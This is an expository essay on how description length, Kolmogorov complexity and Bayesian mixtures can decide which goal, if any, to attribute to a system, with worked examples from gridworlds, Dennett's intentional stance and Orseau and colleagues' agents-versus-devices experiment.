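# Simplicity and compression as criteria for attributing a goal to a system

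## Why one behavior fits many goals, and how simplicity is measured

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining and predicting what a system does by naming something it is trying to bring about. For example, a cat crouches because it wants the bird, and a chess program gives up a pawn to win the game. Philosophers of mind study this practice, as do researchers in agent foundations, the theory of what makes something an agent. Both face the problem that behavior alone does not settle which goal to name. One approach is to choose the goal that gives the shortest description of the behavior, or the goal that is most probable when simple hypotheses start with more weight. This approach borrows from information theory, which measures simplicity as a length in bits.

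A thermostat set to 65 degrees closes a switch when its sensor reads below 65, which turns the heating on, and opens the switch when the reading is higher. Its goal might equally be to keep the room at 65 degrees, to keep its own sensor at 65, or just to have the switch closed at low readings and open at high ones, whatever happens to the temperature afterwards. The room and sensor goals both still fit if someone holds a candle under the sensor, so that the heating goes off and the room grows cold. An observer who favors the room goal can say that the thermostat now has a false belief about the room and is pursuing the same goal on bad information.

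The same problem arises for an object moving through a small grid, where the calculations are easier. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that takes the shortest path to a marked cell from wherever it starts. The natural interpretation is that the marked cell carries a large reward and the other cells carry none. A penalty of one point for every step spent outside the marked cell would produce the same paths, and so would either scheme with all its numbers doubled. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because a system that gains nothing whatever it does has no reason to avoid the shortest path. Amin and Singh note that the zero reward fits every policy in every environment, so no further observation can rule it out.

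### Policy, goal and planner

A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in every situation it could meet. An observer sees only a finite run of moves and has to guess the rest of the policy. A goal is a utility or reward function that an observer attributes to the system to explain its behavior. It assigns a number to each action in each situation or, in some formalisms, to whole histories. A planner is the procedure that turns a goal into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a function from reward functions to policies and use it to represent everything rational or irrational about the person or machine. A perfect planner finds the best policy for any goal. Other planners look only one step ahead, forget, or make the same mistake every time.

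With these terms the trouble in the grid becomes general. For any deterministic policy π, define a reward on situations s and actions a:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

This is the behavior-copying goal. It rewards the system for doing exactly what it does, and π is optimal for it because the reward at each step is at most 1 and π gets 1 at every step. If each step counts nine tenths as much as the step before, π gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while a system that departs from π only on the first move gets 9. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a version that also covers policies that involve chance, in which the reward is 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for any it never takes. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one under this reward.

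The behavior-copying goal specifies exactly which path the system will take, while "reach the marked cell" allows any of several equally short paths. On accuracy alone, the behavior-copying goal therefore fits better than the goal everyone would name.

Behavior-copying goals also exist under a different account of optimal behavior. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a system also earns a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable, so its best policy is partly random. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula for all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in this setting. Each reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the action, plus terms built from a freely chosen function of the state. If that function is zero, the reward is just the log-probability, which is a behavior-copying goal for a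 random policy.

Anything that has a policy therefore has a goal. We can say that a falling stone has the goal of being, at each instant, where Newton's laws put it. This is technically true but useless, because writing the goal down requires already knowing the trajectory.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from behavior, and many reward functions can fit the same behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated the case of optimal behavior and identified degeneracy, the existence of many rewards for which one policy is optimal, as a key issue. To choose among these rewards, they used the heuristic of preferring one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. *Invariance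 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out how much ambiguity remains in principle. An optimal policy that gives some probability to every optimal action determines the reward only up to changes that leave the optimal actions the same. A noisily rational policy, which takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best, rules out more rewards. It still leaves two kinds of change possible, which are shifting reward among the possible outcomes of an action and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. These results all assume a known planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without one, every goal is compatible with every policy.

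### Measuring simplicity in bits

In a grid with ten rows, ten columns and four possible moves in each cell, the behavior-copying goal is much longer than the goal "reach the marked cell". Picking one of four moves takes two bits, so listing the rewarded move for all 100 cells takes 200 bits. "Reach the marked cell" needs only the number of the cell, which fits in seven bits because 2⁷ is 128. This count somewhat understates the length of the short goal, because whoever reads the seven bits must already have a map of the grid, a method for finding shortest paths and a rule for breaking ties, which also take bits to describe. For some systems, brevity hardly helps. If the policy is "move left everywhere", the goal "be rewarded for moving left" is about as short as any goal could be.

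The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to state it in a given language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it with a loop that runs 2,500 times. In his notation, the program is 43 characters long, or 344 bits at eight bits a character. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program for it will almost certainly contain the whole sequence, so it saves no bits. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern. A code that exploits this statistical regularity needs roughly 7,200 bits.

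Kolmogorov complexity, written K, formalizes this. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. The program need not resemble anything a person would write, and x can be anything a string of digits can represent, including a policy, a reward function or a record of behavior. For the repeating sequence, the loop shows that K is at most 344 bits in that language, though a shorter program might exist. Every working program gives an upper limit of this kind, but no algorithm computes K for all inputs, so anyone who wants actual numbers has to use a more restricted language.

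Short descriptions are informative because they are scarce. There are 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n but far fewer short codewords. Grünwald calculates that the chance of compressing a run of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, whatever the code, provided that the code was chosen before the tosses were seen. This condition is essential because anyone who already knows the tosses can design a code that gives that sequence the one-digit codeword 1. Similarly, an observer who can invent the language after watching the system can make the description of any goal as short as she likes.

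### From code lengths to probabilities

Prefix codes provide a way to convert codeword lengths into probabilities. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends. Grünwald's small example assigns 0 to a, 10 to b and 11 to c. If each item gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its codeword, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. Shortening b's codeword to one digit would raise the total to 5/4, and no prefix code has those lengths. By the Kraft inequality, the weights in a prefix code never add up to more than 1, and any set of lengths that stays within this limit belongs to some prefix code. Probabilities can also be converted into lengths. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard result that an outcome of probability P corresponds to a codeword of −log₂ P bits, up to rounding.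 A probability of one in ten corresponds to 3.3 bits, which in practice means a four-bit codeword.

A language for stating hypotheses therefore also defines a prior, the probability each hypothesis has before any evidence comes in. A hypothesis of n bits gets prior weight 2⁻ⁿ. In the grid, each goal of the form "reach cell number k" takes seven bits, so its weight is 1/128. A goal three bits longer gets an eighth of that, and the 200-bit list of rewarded moves gets 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use the same rule to weigh explanations that involve no goal, which they represent as programs that map inputs to outputs.

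Before any behavior is observed, then, the shortest goal is also the goal with the highest prior. A Bayesian takes the prior weights as degrees of belief that each hypothesis is true. Grünwald rejects that reading for the minimum description length method, which he presents as a strategy for finding regularities that can work well even if the world is not simple. Applied to goals, the Bayesian reading assumes that the system has a goal, which the observer is estimating. Grünwald's reading does not require anything to exist beyond the behavior for the estimate to match.

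All these lengths are relative to a reference language, the programming language or universal machine in which one measures them. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. For any two universal languages A and B, meaning languages in which one can write any program at all, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The length of the shortest description of an object x is K_A(x) in programming language A and K_B(x) in language B. These lengths differ by at most a constant that depends on A and B but not on x. The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which is a program that runs programs in B. Adding the interpreter to the front of any description in B gives a description in A, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages exchanged. If one interpreter takes 3,000 bits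 and the other 2,000, no object's complexity differs by more than 3,000 bits between the two languages. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at this result independently in the 1960s.

For an object with a complexity of a million bits, 3,000 bits matter little, but they far exceed the difference between seven bits and 200. There is also no upper limit on c across all pairs of languages.

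### Two stances towards one system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came at goals from another side. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behavior one can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Two ways of predicting are open to an observer. To take the physical stance is to use what one knows of the system's constitution and the laws of physics, "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences" in a phrase of Dennett's that Orseau and colleagues quote. To take the intentional stance is to treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. (Dennett also has a design stance, which predicts from what a thing was built to do.)

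Orseau and colleagues reinterpret three of his examples as comparisons of description length. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained, so Newton's laws explain more for their length. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The goal description is much shorter for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, because "it wants to win at go" takes a few words, while a mechanical description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

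*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* judges such an explanation by whether it unifies different cases, rather than by its length. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Saying that it wants food covers all of these cases and no others, which no single chemical explanation does. A thermostat has no such variety to unify, because one mechanism explains every movement of its switch.

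The choice of stance reflects a disagreement about what makes an attribution right or wrong. Dennett describes two views of belief in *True Believers*, and the same contrast applies to goals. Realists think that having a certain belief is like having a certain virus, an internal matter of fact about which outsiders can make good guesses, while interpretationists think it is more like having talent or style. Orseau and colleagues say that whether a system is an agent is relative to the observer, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently she can apply each kind of explanation.

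To measure a goal's simplicity in bits, someone has to choose a description language, and choosing a language means choosing a prior. A simplicity rule appeals to people in both camps because it seems to replace the observer's judgment with a count of bits, but it is unclear whether the rule removes the observer's choice or moves it into the language and the prior.

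## Choosing the goal that gives the shortest two-part description

The simplest way to put a count of bits to work is to charge for the goal and the behavior together. The observer writes down a goal, then adds whatever a reader who knows the goal would still need in order to reconstruct every move. She chooses the goal that minimizes

L(goal) + L(behavior given goal),

where L is a length in bits. A description in this form is a two-part code. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, which introduced the minimum description length principle, or MDL. Rissanen was writing about statistical models, but the rule applies to any hypothesis that helps to describe data, and a goal is such a hypothesis.

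Grünwald explains the trade-off with points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses most of the points, so the description has to include many large errors. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points. It leaves no errors to record, but its coefficients take many bits, and it usually fits new points from the same source very badly. The total description is shortest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

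Two of the problematic goals from the grid example give descriptions no shorter than a literal record of what the system did. Suppose a system with four possible moves takes 100 steps. The literal record takes 200 bits, at two bits a move. A behavior-copying goal that lists the rewarded move for each step also takes 200 bits, and the reader then needs no further information. The zero reward takes almost no bits to state, but it makes all four moves equally good at every step, so the reader still needs 200 bits to learn which ones the system made. "Reach the marked cell" gives a shorter description than the record because it takes few bits to state and determines most of the moves.

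The main attraction of MDL for attributing goals is that it needs no special rule against contrived or empty goals. It also doesn't require the system to be perfectly rational, because the system's mistakes go into the second part of the code. The result can also be that no goal is worth attributing, if stating any goal would add more length to the description than it saves.

Grünwald and Roos give a more general reason not to choose a goal by fit alone. If a family of hypotheses contains, for every possible set of data, a member that gives those data probability 1, an observer who goes by fit will always choose that family. The behavior-copying goals form such a family. MDL instead assigns the whole family a single probability distribution. Its probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a better fit to some records means a worse fit to others. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, possible records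 of 100 moves, so a family that copies all of them equally well can give each one a probability of only 2⁻²⁰⁰, which corresponds to 200 bits.

### Patterns with exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends the reality of beliefs using a similar criterion. He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than recording it piece by piece, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. His example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and then added a different amount of random noise to each. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, sending the rule and a list of the dots that break it takes far fewer.

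According to a footnote, naming the six pictures A to F and sending a single letter would not really compress them. The naming system would have to cover every picture that 900 dots can form, so its longest names would be as long as the record. The same reasoning applies when an observer coins a one-word name for a long and peculiar goal.

Dennett's criterion counts any saving in description length. This is lenient, because the description of a series of coin tosses can be a bit or two shorter by chance, though hardly ever 20 bits shorter.

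Dennett then applies the idea to the intentional stance. He remarks that chess is interesting because knowing what a player wants usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves. Cutting the options to a tenth saves log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on each move, which comes to about 133 bits over forty moves. That easily exceeds the bits needed to say "She is trying to win", provided that the reader already knows how to play chess. Dennett's other example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. An observer could predict the computer's next move by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or by treating it as a chess player and finding a good move. The second method mostly saves calculation, which description length does not measure.

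Dennett distinguishes describing a noisy picture exactly, describing it as the pattern plus 25 percent noise, and describing only the pattern. Everyday talk about goals is nearly always of the third kind, with no list of exceptions. A two-part code has to be exact, because otherwise an observer could shorten her description by leaving out whatever the goal fails to predict.

### What a mistake costs

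The deviation term is the part of the code that records where behavior departs from what the goal predicts. Orseau and colleagues use a simple model of error, in a gridworld experiment on telling agents from devices, that leads to an exact formula for it. At each step the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. Suppose that there are T steps and A possible actions, that exactly one action is best at each step, and that the agent departs from it k times. The probability of its exact sequence of moves is

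(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻ᵏ × (ε / (A − 1))ᵏ.

The observer does not know ε. If she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages over them, the probability becomes

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (A − 1)ᵏ],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Taking −log₂ of this turns it into a length:

deviation term = log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T, k) + k log₂(A − 1) bits.

Writing the message out directly gives the same formula. The sender first states how many departures there were, which could be any number from 0 to T. She then states at which steps they happened and, for each, which of the A − 1 wrong actions the agent took.

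With 100 steps, four actions and five departures, it takes 6.7 bits to state the number of departures, 26.2 to state when they occur and 7.9 to state which actions replace the expected ones, or about 41 bits altogether. The literal record takes 200. A goal therefore shortens the description if the observer can state it in less than about 159 bits. If "reach the marked cell" takes seven bits, the whole description is about 152 bits shorter than the record. Whether the literal record is the right alternative to compare a goal with is a separate question. Knowing in advance that the error rate ε was 5 percent would reduce the 41 bits only to 36.6.

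| Departures in 100 steps | Deviation term (bits) | Longest goal that still pays (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 193.3 |
| 5 | 40.7 | 159.3 |
| 20 | 107.2 | 92.8 |
| 50 | 182.3 | 17.7 |
| 75 | 203.2 | none |

A goal that predicts only half of a system's moves can still shorten the description if the goal is very short. If a system chooses at random among four actions, its choices will differ from any goal's predictions about 75% of the time, so no goal, however short, will shorten the description.

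The formula also fits Dennett's pictures. A dot has only two colors, so the formula's last piece disappears. If noise has reversed 1 percent of the 900 dots, the exceptions take about 80 bits. At 25 percent they take about 735, so the pattern is still worth stating. At 50 percent they take about 905, slightly more than the 900-bit record. Dennett likewise says that describing his noisiest picture by the rule and its exceptions would tend to be trivially longer.

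Orseau and colleagues' full formula allows for ties. When m actions are equally good, describing a step that follows the goal takes log₂ m bits, because the reader still has to learn which of those actions the agent took. If a system has two equally short ways to go at 30 of its steps, those ties add 30 bits to the description. The zero reward is the extreme case, because all four actions tie at every step.

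The 159 bits are easier to justify than the length of the goal's description, which they must be compared with. Grünwald argues that once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, −log₂ of the probability is the only reasonable length for the data. The length of the hypothesis, however, depends on the code used to describe it, and he warns that the procedure could become arbitrary. Rissanen first proposed choosing the code for hypotheses that minimizes the total length in the worst case. He later developed one-part codes, which encode the data using a whole family of hypotheses without specifying a single one. These remove the arbitrariness when there are finitely many well-behaved families to compare. Similarly, an observer choosing among four candidate goals can give each of them two bits, and the choice of language hardly matters. If any describable goal is a candidate, she needs a code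 for goals, and the length of each goal again depends on the code she chooses.

### Moving the mistakes into the goal

The observer could build the five departures into the goal instead of counting them as mistakes. The goal would then be "reach the marked cell, except that at steps 12, 31, 58, 77 and 90 these other moves are better". The system does exactly what this goal recommends, provided the exceptions leave the best action at the other 95 steps unchanged. Ensuring this takes some care if the system plans ahead.

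The goal now also includes the number of exceptions, their positions and the moves made there. The deviation term previously held this same information, which still takes 40.7 bits in an equally efficient code. The deviation term shrinks to the 6.7 bits needed to state that there were no departures. The total rises by 6.7 bits because the description now contains both a number of exceptions in the goal and a number of departures after it.

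Even this small difference depends on the format. Suppose the deviation term starts with a single bit, 0 if there were no departures and 1 if a number from 1 to 100 follows. Describing the system as one that slips five times now adds 41.7 bits to the simple goal. Describing it as a flawless system whose goal contains five exceptions adds 40.7 bits to the goal and one bit for the deviation term, also 41.7 in total.

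Two descriptions of a system's behavior can have the same total length but draw the line between goal and error in different places. In one, the system has an ordinary goal and sometimes makes mistakes, while in the other it has an odd goal and never makes mistakes. Someone who wants to help the system achieve its goal would have to act quite differently depending on which description is correct.

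The two descriptions make different predictions. If the observer averages over ε as before, the chance of a departure at the next step is (k + 1)/(T + 2). This is 6/102, or about 6 percent, for the system that has departed from its goal five times, and 1/102, or about 1 percent, for the one that never has. If departures continue, an observer who committed to the odd goal in advance will need extra bits for each one. But an observer who may revise the goal afterwards can add the new departures to the goal's list of exceptions, which makes the totals equal again.

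### Errors that depend on the stakes

A constant error rate makes every departure equally expensive. At a rate of 5 percent with four actions, taking the best action costs 0.07 bits and any wrong action costs 5.9, whether it means a slightly longer route or a fall off a cliff. Many models of choice use a softmax rule instead, also called a Boltzmann rule:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b)),

where Q(a) is the total reward the system can expect after taking action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β measures how strongly differences in reward affect its choices. The deviation term is the sum of −log₂ P(a) over the actions taken.

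Suppose that at some step βQ is 0 for the best action, −0.5 for the next best and −6 for each of the other two. The best action then takes 0.7 bits to encode, the next best 1.4 and either of the others 9.3. Because small mistakes take fewer bits than large ones, this model gives a shorter description than a constant error rate does if the system errs mostly when little is at stake, and a longer one if it errs regardless of the stakes. If the three wrong actions are equally bad, and equally bad at every step, the two models make the same predictions, since each non-negative β corresponds to some constant error rate of 75 percent or less.

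With a constant error rate, the deviation term depends only on which action is best, so many different rewards produce the same term. With softmax, it also depends on how much the actions differ in value, so behavior is evidence about the sizes of those differences. Behavior can't determine their overall scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Neither model encodes systematic errors efficiently. Suppose a system always goes left when it is beside a wall, and this is the wrong move at 20 of its 100 steps. The constant-rate code encodes these as 20 unrelated errors, which takes 107 bits. Softmax also encodes each error separately, and lowering β to shorten their codes makes its predictions less certain at the other 80 steps. If the observer can state the rule "beside a wall, go left" in 15 bits, she can add it to the description. No deviations then remain, so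 the deviation term takes only 6.7 bits, and the total is about 22 bits instead of 107.

MDL will therefore find a regular mistake if the hypothesis language can express it. Grünwald describes noise, in Rissanen's philosophy, as the bits left over once the model is given, so one can never rule out that a different model would compress them. The saving of 85 bits doesn't settle whether the new rule belongs in the goal ("it likes going left beside walls") or in the planner ("it wrongly goes left beside walls"), because the two descriptions are about the same length.

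### Compressing the world instead of the agent

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) connects goals to code lengths differently. The agent's actions change the world so that its state takes fewer bits to describe under a particular model, and no record of what the agent did is being compressed.

Let M₂ be a model that gives each possible state X of the world a probability. The matching code describes X in −log₂ P(X | M₂) bits. An agent that acts to make this length as short as possible on average is maximizing the expected value of log P(X | M₂), so that logarithm serves as its utility function. The argument also runs the other way. Given any utility function u on a finite set of states, choose a positive number α and set

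P(X | M₂) = e^(αu(X)) / Σ e^(αu(Y)),

where the sum runs over all states Y. For example, three states with utilities 0, 1 and 2 can have probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Their codewords are then 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits long, so every extra unit of utility saves one bit. In johnswentworth's example of building a house, the model makes houses probable, and the builder shortens the description of the world by turning a pile of lumber into one.

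The expected length is the sum of the entropy of the world's state, which measures how unpredictable that state is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution of states is from M₂. If the agent cannot change the entropy, maximizing utility means bringing that distribution as close to M₂ as possible.

Rissanen's observer looks for a good hypothesis about fixed data, whereas johnswentworth's agent changes the data while the model stays fixed. The equivalence doesn't count the bits needed to state M₂, which could be any number, and it holds for contrived utility functions as much as for natural ones. One commenter objected that somebody might want a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, although every extra hole makes the wall more complex. The reply was to choose an M₂ that gives smooth walls even longer codewords than walls with holes. "Compressible"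 here means only "has a short codeword under the model that matches this utility function", so the equivalence gives an observer no reason to prefer one goal to another. Even a behavior-copying goal has a matching M₂, under which the most compressible history is the one in which the system does what it actually does.

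## Weighing agent against device by Bayes' rule

A goal can describe a system's behavior more briefly than the literal record and still be a poor explanation, because a description without a goal may be just as short. Suppose a system moves left 100 times in a row. The goal "get as far left as possible" reduces the record from 200 bits to a handful, but so does the rule "always move left", without using a goal. To find out whether a goal adds anything, an observer has to compare descriptions that use goals with the best descriptions that don't. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with Bayes' rule in *Agents and Devices*.

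### Two mixtures and a posterior

The system receives an input and returns an output at every time step. A device is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next output. To describe the system as an agent, the observer names a utility function u and works out which actions are best for u in the system's environment. She assumes that the system usually takes one of these actions but errs at random, at an unknown rate.

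The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so she averages over all of them. Each device d has a prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outputs, the device hypothesis gives the behavior the probability

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x).

The agent hypothesis gives it the probability

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x),

where π_u(y | x) is the probability that an error-prone pursuer of u would produce those outputs. Orseau and colleagues call each average a mixture. They give the two hypotheses equal prior odds and assume that nothing else could explain the behavior, so that

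P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For example, suppose a system moves left three times. The observer considers two equally weighted devices, "always left" and "always right", so M_d is 1/2. She also considers four equally weighted goals. One makes left the best move each time and gives the three moves a probability of 0.73, while the other three give them almost none. M_g is a quarter of 0.73, or 0.18, and the probability that the system is an agent is 0.18/0.68, or about 27 percent. The agent hypothesis is less probable here partly because it spreads its weight over four candidates rather than two.

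Averaging therefore penalizes each hypothesis for its size. M_d can't be smaller than any single term in the sum, so the code length for the behavior under the device hypothesis exceeds the length under the best device by at most log₂(1/w_d), the number of bits needed to name that device. The same bound holds for goals. If the two hypotheses are equally probable a priori, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor M_g/M_d, and the logarithm of this ratio is the compression gain from describing the system as an agent rather than as a device.

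The same calculation ranks individual explanations. The posterior probability of a particular goal is half the goal's weight times the probability of the behavior given that goal, divided by the average of M_g and M_d. An observer can thus conclude that a system is probably an agent while remaining unsure what its goal is.

### Priors over everything computable

The formula doesn't determine which devices and goals to include. If computing power were no obstacle, Orseau and colleagues would include every device that a program can describe, with weight 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits on some reference machine. This is a version of Solomonoff's mixture, the standard universal prior. If a 300-bit program describes the system correctly, encoding the behavior with the mixture takes at most 300 bits more than encoding it with that program, however long the system runs.

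They suggest the same kind of prior for reward functions. The agent is then AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a Bayesian agent that is optimal across all computable environments and rewards. The observer starts with the actions and asks which reward functions would lead AIXI to take them, whereas one would normally start with a reward function and ask what AIXI would do.

However, a program for a device can contain a planner and a goal, so a universal device mixture can imitate any agent with a bounded increase in program length. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can ever distinguish the two hypotheses using universal priors. Orseau and colleagues also mention a computable alternative, the speed prior, which depends on computing time as well as program length. Their experiment uses two small, hand-picked classes of hypotheses, for which they can calculate the averages, instead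 of either prior.

### A triangle among four balloons

The system in the experiment is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenter can make it follow any sequence of moves, so the verdict of agent or device concerns only the path, not what produced it.

The agent hypothesis contains four goals, one for each balloon, with a weight of 1/4 each. Reaching the chosen balloon earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. For each goal, the observer solves the maze in advance, so she knows the best moves from every position.

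Devices have much less information. A device responds only to its last move and to what lies in the next cell in that direction, which is a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴) such devices. Orseau and colleagues also allow devices to err, with a separate unknown distribution over moves in each context. If the system has been in a context n times and made a certain move on k of them, the device mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. The probability is 1/4 on the first visit and rises to 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7 if the system keeps responding in the same way.

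The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln M, which are code lengths in nats. A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. Recording a move literally takes ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between the two code lengths.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for device |
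| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | 31 million to 1 for device |
| Switching goals midway | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the agent description is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats shorter, or about ten bits. The Bayes factor is therefore e^6.85, or about 940. If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is now 940/941, or 99.9 percent. An observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would now consider the two almost equally likely.

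The circling result can be reconstructed as follows. The smallest circle takes four moves around a block of four cells, so it involves four contexts if all the cells are empty. In 25 steps the system meets three of these contexts six times and the other seven times, always with the same response. Multiplying the probabilities above gives the device description a code length of 18.08 nats. (Orseau and colleagues print 18.01, but their printed posterior also implies 18.08.) A literal record of the 25 moves takes 34.7 nats. The agent description is longer still, at 37.48 nats, because no balloon, taken as the goal, explains the circle.

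The slow route to the blue balloon takes 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gives odds for agency about a hundred times higher than the direct path to the magenta balloon. According to Orseau and colleagues, the blue balloon is difficult to reach, and this makes up for the poor route. The posterior measures how confident an observer should be that the agent hypothesis is better than the device hypothesis, not how competently the system pursues its goal. That confidence depends on how much behavior she has seen and how badly devices predict it.

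Neither hypothesis describes the random path well. A literal record of its 100 moves takes 138.6 nats, which is less than the description under either hypothesis. The device hypothesis gets a posterior of 92 percent only because the calculation includes no third hypothesis. If the observer had added "moves at random" with the same prior, it would have been at least 20 times as probable as the device hypothesis.

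### Letting the goal change

In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns around before reaching it, and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this path well. With a fixed goal, the agent description takes 92.14 nats and the device description takes 64.49, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the system is a device.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum pointed out in 2009 that people often switch goals partway through a path. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues use a switching prior, which averages over all possible sequences of goals. After step t, the agent switches goals with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps its current one. With this prior, the agent description takes only 30.30 nats, and the odds become 700 trillion to one in favor of agency.

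Allowing for switches adds little when none occur, at most ln(t + 1) nats over t steps, or 3.9 nats for 50 steps. Each switch adds about ln(t + 1) nats for the timing and ln 4 for the choice of the new goal. At step 20 the total is 4.4 nats, slightly more than the literal record of three moves, so a new goal has to explain at least four moves to save more nats than it adds. This prevents an observer from positing a new goal at every step, which is why Orseau and colleagues say that a system can switch goals and remain an agent as long as the switches are rare.

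The posterior also changes as the triangle moves. Between steps 3 and 19 it counts against the magenta balloon, and clearly does so from step 10, when the triangle enters a corridor, but it doesn't yet favor any one of the other balloons. After the triangle turns around, the observer is unsure again. She becomes certain that the goal is the green balloon only once the triangle has passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

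The path is the same in both calculations. The observer changed only what she counts as an agent, and this moved the odds by a factor of almost 10²⁷. She made no matching change for devices, because the experiment doesn't allow them to change their rule partway. This may not have mattered much for this path, but a system that followed walls on its left for a while and then walls on its right would need a similar allowance.

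### How the choice of candidates affects the verdicts

With four goals, naming the right one takes only two bits. If the observer added equally weighted goals that the path to the magenta balloon doesn't serve at all, each of the original four would have less weight, and the agent hypothesis would lose its advantage once the list reached about 3,800 goals. In a language for goals, "reach the magenta balloon" would therefore have to take less than about 12 bits for the agent hypothesis to keep its advantage. That is more than enough to name a cell in a small maze, but it may not be enough in a language that can express any goal.

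The list of four goals also excludes the most troublesome kind, those that copy a device's behavior. If the observer added one for each of the 4²⁴ deterministic devices, the agent hypothesis could describe circling as well as the device hypothesis does, apart from small differences in how the two treat errors and unvisited contexts. The clear result for circling therefore depends on the observer deciding beforehand that "turn right at every step" is not a goal.

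Wall-following is a less extreme case. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the system "wants to avoid walls", but they answer that it seems to lose its agency once one describes it with a simple reactive rule for turning when there is a wall ahead. They may be right, but their figures don't test this, because avoiding walls is not one of the four goals. The odds of 31 million to one favour the reactive rule over heading for a balloon as an explanation of the path. To test the suggestion, the observer would have to add a goal about walls, use ln 5 nats to name one goal in five, and see whether the agent description was shorter than 26.09 nats.

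The devices are also at a disadvantage because they have no information about their position. The best move towards a balloon depends on the row and column, which only the agent hypothesis uses. A device that has just moved up and has an empty cell ahead lacks the information to determine whether to turn into a corridor there. Part of the evidence for agency on the two balloon runs is thus evidence that the system's moves depend on its position.

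Letting devices sense their position wouldn't necessarily help them. On a path that never visits the same cell twice, every context would be new, and the device mixture would need 1.39 nats for each move, as much as the literal record. Sensing the direction of the magenta balloon would be more useful. A device could then follow the rule "move towards the balloon if the way is clear", which in open ground does what an agent would do. It is unclear whether an observer would call such a rule a reflex or a simple way of wanting the balloon. The calculation can't settle this for her, because it starts after she has sorted the candidates into devices and agents.

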